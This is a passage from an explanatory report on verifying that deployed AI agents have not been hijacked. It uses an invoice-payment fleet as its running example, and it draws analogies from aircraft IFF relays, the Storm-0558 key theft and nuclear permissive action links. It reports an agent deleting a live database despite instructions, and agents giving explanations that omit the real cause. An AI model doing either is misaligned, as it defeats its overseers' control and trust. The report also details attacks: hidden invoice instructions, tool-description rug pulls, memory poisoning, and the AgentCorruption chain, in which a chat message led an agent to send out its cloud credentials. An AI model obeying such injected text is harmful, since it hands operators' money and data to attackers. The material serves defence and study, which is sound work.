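# How operators can verify that their AI agents have not been hijacked

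## What is a hijacked AI agent, and what would show that an agent is not one?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its input, calls a tool such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

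An operator is the organisation that deploys agents and answers for them. Its fleet is all of its agents, which are often copies of a single model. A principal is a person or body entitled to give an agent a particular order; a finance director may be a principal for supplier payments but not for hiring. An agent's context is all the input the model has when it decides what to do: orders, documents, tool results and memory. To act on other systems, an agent needs credentials, or tokens, which are data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it.

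Hijacking means turning a deployed agent to a purpose that no principal authorised, by any route. (The word often has a narrower sense. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from 2025, it covers only attacks that hide instructions in data the agent reads.)

The example throughout is an invented company that runs 2,000 agents to pay supplier invoices. Each agent makes 50 payments a day of at most €5,000 each. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent compares it with the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the bank a payment instruction along with its token. The fleet makes 100,000 payments a day, worth up to €500 million, which is far too many for people to check one by one. One agent could send out €250,000 in a day without breaking its limit. Ten hijacked agents could send out €2.5 million in 500 payments, which would be half a percent of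 the day's payments.

### Impersonation and redirection

In impersonation, an attacker who wants the fleet's money can copy an agent's token and send payment instructions from another machine, while the real agent goes on working normally. In redirection, the real agent makes the attacker's payments itself, from the company's own servers and with its own token. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, makes roughly this distinction in its Top 10 for agents, which has separate entries for "identity and privilege abuse" and "agent goal hijack".

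An operator can end an impersonation by cancelling the agent's token and issuing a new one. This does not fix a redirection, because the new token goes to the same misdirected agent.

Redirection is also much harder to see from outside. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" at a supercomputing centre. A researcher asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, and the agent reads a log in which an attacker has planted instructions. The agent then opens files from project B. Since the researcher belongs to both projects, the operating system records only permitted activity by a legitimate user. The attacker has stolen no password and gained no extra privileges. The paper contains no experiments, but its argument doesn't depend on them, because access controls specify what an account may do and don't include the task the agent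 was given.

A hijacking doesn't require a leaked credential either. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes an outsider who persuades an agent to train the outsider's model on an organisation's processors. The agent uses the organisation's credentials for the outsider but never reveals them. An invoice agent that sends €4,900 to a stranger's account also uses its credentials for the wrong person without revealing them.

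### Five routes

Prompt injection needs the least access. An attacker who cannot log in to anything can still write instructions into material that the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email. An attacker targeting the invoice fleet might add a line of white text on a white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. Messages between agents can also carry injected instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes how one agent can treat a compromised agent's output as authoritative, and how messages that each look harmless can add up to an attack.

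An attacker with a stolen credential can bypass the model altogether, without having to write a prompt that manipulates it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) therefore seems right to classify token theft and account takeover as threats to infrastructure.

An attacker with access to the agent's environment can alter its system prompt (its standing instructions), its tools or its memory. A tool may be harmless when inspected and change after deployment, which is known as a rug pull. *Agents of Chaos* reports that poisoned memory can have no effect for many sessions until a later task retrieves it. An attacker may not need to change a tool's code, because the model also reads the tool's name and description. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts instructions hidden there as a separate attack.

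An attacker may hijack an agent by altering its model. Someone can train a backdoor into the model, which is a behaviour that a particular input triggers, or an intruder can replace its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent with clean weights can still be hijacked, because attackers can plant similar dormant behaviour in its workflows or in the template that wraps each message before the model reads it.

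An insider can hijack agents without any of this. A payments manager who has the right to approve suppliers approves a shell company that she owns, and the agents pay its invoices exactly as instructed. Every component works, but this still counts as hijacking because the company gave her that authority to buy things for the company, and no principal authorised her to use it for her own benefit.

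### The confused deputy

The fault behind prompt injection is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

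Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to amend the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

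Hardy's remedy is the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it, so the attack fails without the compiler having to check file names.

An invoice agent is the same kind of deputy, because it holds the company's authority to pay and reads documents from strangers. However, a language model also lacks any separation between instructions and data. David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command into a web form, for example. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the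 database never runs data as a command. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not the tokens used as credentials) and predicts the next. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the fault.

Developers label the parts of a context, marking some text as the user's and some as the output of a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how these labels affect models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage had. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text affected its scores more than the labels did. Text in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning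 under its proper label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% where it measured the most.

Capabilities still help, but less than they would have at Tymshare. A token that works only for registered suppliers' accounts would block the payment to a stranger, but an attacker could still use injected text to get the agent to pay a registered supplier for goods that never arrived.

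Newer models resist hijacking far better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. But people who keep inventing attacks still succeed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* records at least one success against each of the 13 models. If each of the 2,000 invoice agents faced 15 attempts and the 2% rate from Gray Swan's test carried over, attackers would hijack about 40 of them.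 However, the same attacks may well work on every copy of a model, so the true number could be close to zero or close to the whole fleet.

### What an operator would have to show

Much of the evidence an operator can collect relies on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a sound procedure, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An operator who has recorded the hash of an approved system prompt can recompute it later to check whether the text has changed.

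A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature for exactly that message, so the signature can't be reused on another one. A valid signature proves that someone used the private key, but not that the right person held it or that the order they signed was sensible.

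"This agent is not hijacked" is too large a statement to check directly. It breaks down into five smaller claims, which for one payment by the invoice fleet are these:

1. This is the right agent: the instruction came from a particular agent in the company's fleet, and not from someone with a copy of its token.
2. Its software is unaltered: the model, system prompt and tools are the versions that the company approved.
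3. Someone entitled authorised the action: a principal with power over such payments ordered it, directly or through a standing rule.
4. The action follows from that order and not from other text: nothing in the invoice, the memory or a tool's output supplied a different purpose.
5. The authority is still current: nobody has withdrawn the order, the agent's permission or the principal's own powers.

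Each can fail while the others hold.

| What happens | The claim that fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A thief sends payments with a copied token | Right agent | The real agent's software is intact and its authority is current |
| An intruder rewrites the system prompt on the server | Unaltered software | The payment comes from the right agent, with a current token |
| A clerk with no power over payments orders one | Entitled order | The right agent, with intact software, does what the clerk asked |
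| Hidden text in an invoice changes the account number | Action follows from the order | The right agent, with intact software, has a current order to pay that supplier |
| An agent pays under an approval that the company withdrew last week | Current authority | The right agent, with intact software, follows an order that was once valid |
| A manager approves her own shell company | Possibly none | All five, if her job includes approving suppliers |

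No single check covers the list because each draws on different evidence. Comparing software hashes exposes an intruder's edit but misses a backdoor that was already there when the company approved the model. It is also little use for memory, which is supposed to change daily. A manager's signature is good evidence that an order is authentic, but it doesn't show why the agent chose a certain bank account. Li finds the same gap in several established controls. Authentication establishes who the user is, and logging records what the agent did, but neither shows whether an action came from the user's request or from text that an attacker supplied.

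The claim that the action follows from the order is the hardest to support. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), published on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan ask, "How do you sign semantics?" Signatures and hashes apply to exact strings of characters, and an agent's reasons for a payment are not in that form.

How much an operator must rely on this claim depends on how narrowly the principal words the order. If a manager signs each payment with its amount and account number, a simple comparison with the signed order will catch a changed account. An order to "pay whatever invoices come in" includes no amount or account number to check a payment against. But signing 100,000 payments a day by hand would defeat most of the purpose of using agents, and Li points out that in exploratory work, users may not be able to state a task's limits in advance.

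### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can also do something nobody authorised when no attacker is involved. CAISI lists this risk, harm from "uncompromised models", separately from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 publicly reported events, including 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which did real harm. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Because the catalogue includes only disclosed events, it cannot show how often agents fail. The paper also compares the catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, which does not cover such failures because every case involves an attacker.

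Whether an agent has been hijacked depends on where its purpose came from. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to download invoices but also exports other files. The fault is "objective corruption" if an attacker's text has become the agent's working goal, and "scope overreach" if the agent has only read its task too broadly. A log of file transfers would have the same entries in either case, because the agent exports the same files.

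*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) proves that any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could also have come from a badly trained agent with a clean memory. The paper also tests three existing methods for identifying the cause of a failure from logs, using 64 failures caused by poisoned memory. One method wrongly attributed all 64 to the model. An operator who believed that result would retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Asking the agent may not help, because it can give a fluent explanation that omits the memory or document behind its action (*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026).

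The proof concerns logs and examinations of the model, and an investigator who can inspect the agent's memory has more evidence. Suppose an invoice agent pays the same bill twice. It may have misread a reminder as a new invoice, or someone may have planted a note in its memory saying that this supplier always bills in two parts. The company can suspend the agent without knowing which happened. But to decide what to repair, it needs a copy of the memory from that day and a record of every document in the model's context, neither of which is in a list of payments.

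## How have valid credentials and trusted agents come to serve the wrong party?

People can often misuse someone else's authority without defeating the check that protects it. The check gives a correct result, but whoever relies on it takes the result to prove more than it does. Air forces had this problem long before software agents existed.

### A correct answer from the wrong aircraft

Since the Second World War, military aircraft have carried "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio set that replies when an air defence station questions it. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, covers its history in his textbook *Security Engineering*. The early sets sent an identifying number, which an enemy could record and transmit later in a replay attack. The usual defence is for the station to send a challenge, a new random number that the aircraft's set encrypts with a secret key.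 The station then checks the answer, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because it was made from a different number.

An enemy can pass a challenge that only friendly aircraft can answer by relaying it to one of them. Anderson retells a story from a South African Air Force officer about the war in Angola and Namibia in the late 1980s. Cuban MiGs waited in southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking targets there, then flew openly towards the South African air defences. When the defences challenged them, the MiGs relayed the challenge to Angolan ground batteries, which transmitted it to one of the bombers. The bomber's set answered correctly, the reply travelled back by the same route, and the defences let the MiGs through to bomb a camp in Namibia.

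The story may be wrong in its details. A former officer of South Africa's communications security agency later told Anderson that the country's sets didn't yet use cryptography, and that crews switched them off over enemy territory. Anderson kept the story as an illustration, and says he has heard of similar tricks being used in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East.

The attack works without stealing a key or breaking the cipher. A correct answer proved that a set with the right key had received the challenge, but the defenders wrongly took it as proof that the approaching aircraft was carrying that set. A precise enough clock could have exposed the relay, because radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a detour through a bomber 50 kilometres away adds about a third of a millisecond. Internet delays vary by far more than that, so timing is little help with software agents. A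 bank could stop a thief from reusing recorded instructions by sending the invoice company's agents a new challenge with every payment, but a thief who had found a way to make a real agent answer could still get through.

### A stolen signing key

In cloud systems, a sign-in service usually checks the user once and issues a digitally signed token that identifies the user. Other services accept the token if its signature is valid, so the user does not have to enter a password for every request.

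In May and June 2023, intruders used forged tokens to read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In a 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, linked the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

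The intruders had a private signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021, but it still worked in 2023 because the company had stopped replacing its consumer keys after the manual procedure caused an outage, and it had no automatic procedure. A consumer key should not have opened government mail, which runs on separate business accounts. But in 2018 Microsoft had begun to publish the keys for both kinds of account in one place, and the programmers of its mail service wrongly assumed that a shared software library would check which kind of key had signed a token.

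The mail service checked each forged token and correctly found that it was signed with a Microsoft key. Microsoft and its customers took such a signature to mean that the sign-in service had verified a real user, but no user had signed in. Changing the victims' passwords would not have stopped the intruders, because they could keep forging new tokens. Microsoft had to make its services reject tokens signed with that key.

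The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for more expensive logging that recorded each access to a mail item, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access. Many other customers didn't have those logs. The Board judged the intrusion preventable. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key.

An operator that signs every agent's token with one key runs a similar risk. A thief with the invoice company's key could impersonate any of its 2,000 agents or sign a token for a new agent that the company never created.

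### Amazon Q and Salesloft Drift

Two cases in the summer of 2025 involved AI products directly. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. Amazon's automated build system had exposed an access token with excessive permissions. In July an outsider used the token to add a file to the public code of the assistant's VS Code extension, with instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process then packaged the file and published it in official version 1.84.0. Programmers had installed the extension nearly a million times.

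Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, said in its security bulletin that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running and that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. In a reconstruction published on 30 July 2025, Zenity Labs, which researches AI agent security, traced the case to a rogue code change and "automation missteps".

A customer's editor downloaded the extension from its real publisher. This proved that Amazon had released this version, and customers reasonably inferred that Amazon had meant to release everything in it. Comparing hashes would not have helped, because a customer's copy would have matched the official release. An operator that installs updates automatically approves them before anyone there has seen them. Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to find such a file, but it also delays urgent repairs.

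The intruders who stole from Salesloft in August took access tokens and did not tamper with the AI model. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and enters their details in the company's customer database, often one run by Salesforce. Drift held a token for each customer's database so that it could enter these details. The security firm Mandiant found that the intruders had been in Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, and had then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens.

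Between 8 and 18 August the thieves used those tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce databases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The thieves searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token.

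Salesforce verified that each request came with a token issued to Drift. Customers took that to mean that Drift was making the request, but the thieves were making it from other machines. This was plain impersonation, so revoking the tokens ended it, but the passwords and keys in the stolen records kept working until each victim found and changed them. None of the 700 organisations had to make any mistake beyond trusting a supplier that kept all the tokens within one intruder's reach.

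### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Thieves used Drift's tokens to gain access to many companies through one supplier. In 2026, two groups of researchers showed how an attacker could use one of an operator's agents to gain access to all the others. Both groups studied Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which AWS customers run their agents.

A program on AWS acts through a role, a named set of permissions. AWS gives the program temporary credentials for its role and checks each request against those permissions. An operator can write a role for each agent that covers only that agent's data. AgentCore's starter toolkit saved developers this work with a single command that created the agent, its memory store, its code repository, and a role.

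Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions in these automatic roles. Many of them applied to every resource of a given type in the account, when the agent needed only its own. An agent with such a role could:

- read other agents' memories and write false entries into them;
- download the packaged code of other agents, and of unrelated programs;
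- start other agents, including ones with greater privileges;
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which are sandboxes with roles of their own. A weak agent could therefore act with the permissions of a strong interpreter.

To open another agent's memory, an attacker also needed its identifier, which included a random string. Unit 42 downloaded the other agent's code package and found the identifier in one of its files. An operator reviewing the role line by line might have accepted the permission to read code as a small risk, without seeing that it also exposed the identifier needed to rewrite another agent's memory. The researchers named the arrangement Agent God Mode.

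AWS's access control worked correctly here, since the credentials were valid and the role allowed the requests. The operator had wrongly assumed that an agent's role permitted only what its job required. In the invoice company, an agent that only answers suppliers' questions about opening hours could have written a new bank account number into the memory of an agent that pays them.

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to the documentation. The advice is sound, but people whose agents are already running will see it only if they reread the documentation. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, an article from a security vendor, points out that organisations that missed the distinction between testing and production are exposed. Mitigant built a repeatable test of the weakness in which a malicious agent with the toolkit's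 role shares an account with a victim agent. The article also recommends replacing the toolkit with AWS's newer command-line tool.

Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent. On 8 October 2026, Zenity's researchers published AgentCorruption, an attack that provided a way to gain that control. It began with a chat message to an agent open to the public, such as a customer support bot.

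AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine to separate it from other agents. Inside the machine, a metadata service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role. The software needs these credentials, but a member of the public chatting with the agent should never see them. In *AgentCorruption* (2026), Cornelißen recounts how the researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch its credentials and send them to a server the researchers controlled. The agent did so, as did another agent with a command-line tool.

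The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer. With them, the researchers could list every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, download the agents' source code and read their users' private conversations. They could also start internal agents that the operator had never meant to expose and collect the keys that agents used for outside services. AWS again found the credentials and the role valid. But the requests no longer came from the agent, and the agent had never had a legitimate reason to access the other agents' data.

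The stolen credentials expired after some hours. To keep control for longer, the researchers added entries to other agents' long-term memory that made them fetch instructions from the attacker's web page before every answer. If an operator had discovered the theft and waited for the credentials to expire, its agents would still have been fetching the attacker's instructions while running their original code under their proper roles. Cornelißen rightly considers this the most unpleasant part, because users keep talking to what seems to be the company agent they know.

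Zenity chose the tools and instructions for its test agent, so the experiment doesn't show how many customers' agents would have handed over their credentials. A well-trained model might refuse, and an agent that couldn't send data out could not have complied. But the rest of the chain didn't depend on the model, because the role's permissions determined what the stolen credentials could access. A narrow role would have limited the damage to the one public agent.

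AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". According to Zenity's timeline, which Cornelißen reproduces, AWS closed the report about the metadata service as "informative" in April 2026. By then AWS had already changed that service. From 14 February, new agents used a stricter version that requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting credentials. This makes the theft harder for an agent that can only make simple web requests.

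The broad role lasted longer. Zenity reported it on 12 January and found it unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had removed the permissions to start other agents, read their private conversations and fetch secrets from AWS's central store. AWS reasonably argues that its access checks worked as documented, but it then withdrew the most dangerous permissions, so the disagreement now seems to be mostly about the word "vulnerability". Unit 42 had first written to AWS about overly broad automatic roles on 17 November 2025, so AWS took at least seven months to narrow the default. The new default may not apply to agents created before the change, so operators should inspect those agents' roles.

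*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a vulnerability in Google's agent platform as well: researchers with a single edit permission could take over every other agent in the same project. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described two further flaws in AgentCore, both in its developer software, that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and reach AWS credentials.

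Suppose the invoice company also runs 20 public chat agents, and an attacker has a 2% chance of hijacking each one, independently of the others. The chance of hijacking at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If each chat agent has its own narrow role, the attacker would control 0.4 agents on average, none of which can pay an invoice. If they all have a role like AgentCore's old default, hijacking any one of them is enough to reach the whole fleet, so the attacker has a 33% chance of reaching the 2,000 payment agents as well. That chance would be lower if the chat agents were identical copies that tended to resist or fail together, and would fall to 2% if they always did.

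### Demonstrations and crimes

In *AgentCorruption* (2026), published the day after Zenity's disclosure, the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it found no sign that criminals had used AgentCorruption. Many of the best-known attacks on agents are likewise demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own accounts or a consenting company's product. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026. One team attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

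An earlier demonstration defeated the approval prompt, which many organisations treat as their main safeguard. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how the firm Invariant Labs built a tool in April 2025 that offered a random fact of the day. After installation, the tool changed its own description and added instructions for how the agent should use the user's real WhatsApp connection, which was a separate tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to a stranger. The user's approval of the WhatsApp tool was genuine, but it did not cover what another tool's description might later make the agent do with it.

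Confirmed crimes are fewer, and stolen credentials play a large part in them, as at Salesloft. Criminals have also given orders to agents directly. In August 2025 thieves published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The security firm StepSecurity found that the malicious code used AI coding agents already installed on victims' computers to search for files containing passwords and keys. The agents ran with the victims' permissions.

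Attempts are much more common than confirmed losses. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in prompt injection detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed. If invoices contained hidden instructions at that rate, the invoice fleet would read about 1,000 such invoices a day.

That comparison is rough, because Check Point sees the traffic of its own customers, which may look nothing like a stream of invoices. A detection also doesn't mean that an agent was hijacked, since the detector may have flagged harmless text or the agent may have ignored the instructions. Part of the rise could come from better detection or from agents reading more outside material. The figure is some reason for operators to treat hidden instructions as a routine hazard, but it doesn't measure how many agents obey them.

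Counts of confirmed crimes can understate how often agents are redirected. Token thieves work from unfamiliar machines, and a service can often find their requests in its logs once it knows what to look for. Redirecting an agent leaves no such trace, so an operator may record a bad payment as a mistake or never notice it. The small number of known losses from prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that the true number is small.

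### Which claim failed

In the table, "right agent" means the right aircraft or user in cases without an AI agent. AgentCorruption has three rows because a different claim failed at each stage.

| Case | Check that passed | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed aircraft identification | Correct answer to a new challenge | Right agent: another aircraft had produced the answer |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Valid signature from a Microsoft key | Right agent: no user had signed in. Current authority: the key was two years past its planned retirement |
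| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Official release from the real publisher | Unaltered software: an outsider had added instructions before the release |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Valid token issued to Drift | Right agent: thieves were using copies of the token |
| Agent God Mode, 2026 | Valid credentials and a role that allowed the request | Entitled order: no principal had told one agent to use another's memory, code or privileges |
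| AgentCorruption: the chat message | Agent open to the public | Entitled order: a visitor could ask questions but had no right to the agent's credentials |
| AgentCorruption: the stolen credentials | Valid credentials and a role that allowed the request | Right agent: the requests came from the researchers' computer |
| AgentCorruption: the poisoned memory | Real agent with its own code and role | Action follows from the order: a planted memory supplied the purpose |

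## What do the locks on nuclear weapons teach about delegated authority?

An agent that holds its own bank token has both the means and the permission to pay, so anyone who takes over the agent gets both. Around 1960 the United States had much the same problem with its nuclear weapons in Europe. It responded by putting a lock on each weapon, with a code that commanders could keep elsewhere.

### Weapons on allied runways

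The United States could not keep a large enough army in Western Europe to stop the Soviet armoured invasion it feared, so it relied on nuclear weapons and placed many of them with allied forces. US law required Americans to keep custody of the weapons in peacetime. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee visited 15 installations in eight countries and found that this custody meant very little. At a later closed hearing, the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Americans had only "token custody" and had for practical purposes handed the weapons over (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962).

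The visitors saw allied aircraft on some runways ready to take off with working nuclear bombs. A foreign pilot sat in the cockpit, and a single young American sentry stood outside. By one account, someone asked a sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without orders, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. A 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, describes an official asking President Kennedy in late 1961, "do you realise that a Belgian pilot could start World War III?"

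Holifield's committee also worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. Agnew suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. This became the permissive action link, or PAL, which stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM-160 for short. The order covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, in American units as well as allied ones. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had sent him a paper with four possible aims for such a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty:

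1. stopping one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards gave some protection against a disturbed individual. He didn't think the locks available in 1962 could fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

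The equipment was fairly crude. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Crews would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

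Wiesner priced five programmes. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept at high alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) dates the work's completion to September 1962, but that can't be right, since Holifield's committee was still discussing the funding request that month.

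### How the locks work

The US government keeps the design of PALs secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never had a security clearance, reconstructed what he could from declassified papers, laboratory reports and library books. At the end of his research, he said he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work.

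A prototype that Los Alamos described in January 1961 shows the general idea. An operator would send a coded signal through a connector on the outside of the weapon, and a cable would carry it to a decoder deep inside. An open switch there interrupted the arming circuits until the correct signal closed it. To bypass the decoder, a thief would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it.

The earliest locks took three-digit codes. Later types took four and then six digits, and the most advanced type on public record, Category F, takes twelve. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. Designers therefore limited the number of wrong tries. If a lock allowed ten tries (the real limits aren't public), a thief would have a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code and a one in 100 billion chance of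 guessing a twelve-digit code.

Later PALs also accept several kinds of code. Different codes can arm different groups of weapons, and others disarm a weapon, test the lock or change its key.

A thief with tools might try to wire around the lock instead of entering a code, and designers saw early on that this attack was harder to stop. The first PALs were fairly easy to bypass. Engineers then buried the locks deeper and enclosed the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Piercing the skin or entering too many wrong codes makes the weapon unusable unless the factory rebuilds it. Bellovin repeats a weapons designer's remark that bypassing a PAL should be extremely difficult.

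Bellovin infers how permissive action links (PALs) work. Nuclear safety systems keep electrical energy away from the detonators, and he found hints in several sources that PALs do the same. He therefore supposes that a PAL controls switches in the high-voltage path, using rotors like those of wartime cipher machines in the early models and a microprocessor in the newer ones. The Los Alamos prototype instead interrupted the arming circuits, an earlier stage, so it fits his general idea better than the location he proposes. He also considered whether the weapon might store the timing of its explosion in encrypted form, so that it couldn't go off properly without the code, but he found no published evidence for this.

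PALs are separate from the devices that prevent accidents. One of those devices responds only to a 24-bit pattern that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern isn't secret, because it is meant to rule out accidents, not to stop thieves. Other sensors check that the weapon has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight.

Bellovin began his research because a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA) had said that NSAM-160 led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin found no sign that PALs used it, and their codes are too short for any known public-key method. He hypothesizes that the NSA may have invented digital signatures, a form of public-key cryptography, to authenticate arming codes.

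### The always/never dilemma

Commanders want a nuclear weapon that always works when someone with authority orders its use, and never works otherwise. People who study nuclear command call this the always/never dilemma, because a lock that makes unauthorised use harder can also hinder authorised use.

Lemnitzer made the case for "always" at the 1962 hearing. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he expected communications to be poor in a nuclear war, and he feared that American troops would be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. A device introduced in a hurry, he said, could leave the United States "disarmed in effect". His worry was reasonable, since Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Even the committee,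 which had originally pressed for locks, thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships.

Submarines had the worst communications. Extremely low frequency radio reaches them underwater, but Bellovin gives its rate as one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to arrive. A modern digital signature of 512 bits would take about eight and a half hours.

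Wiesner answered such objections by saying that commanders could hold the codes at any level. If necessary, they could even give the code to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as it had been before the lock. This flexibility made the locks easier for officers to accept, but it also let a commander cancel the locks' protection without altering the hardware.

According to Bellovin, officers also resented the suggestion that they were untrustworthy. They accepted the locks because they could then move weapons close to the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, installation was slow. In 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey apparently still had no PAL, while the army and air force of one of those countries were in a stand-off over American nuclear weapons. In 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks,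 and submarine missiles had a comparable control only by 1997.

### Eight zeros

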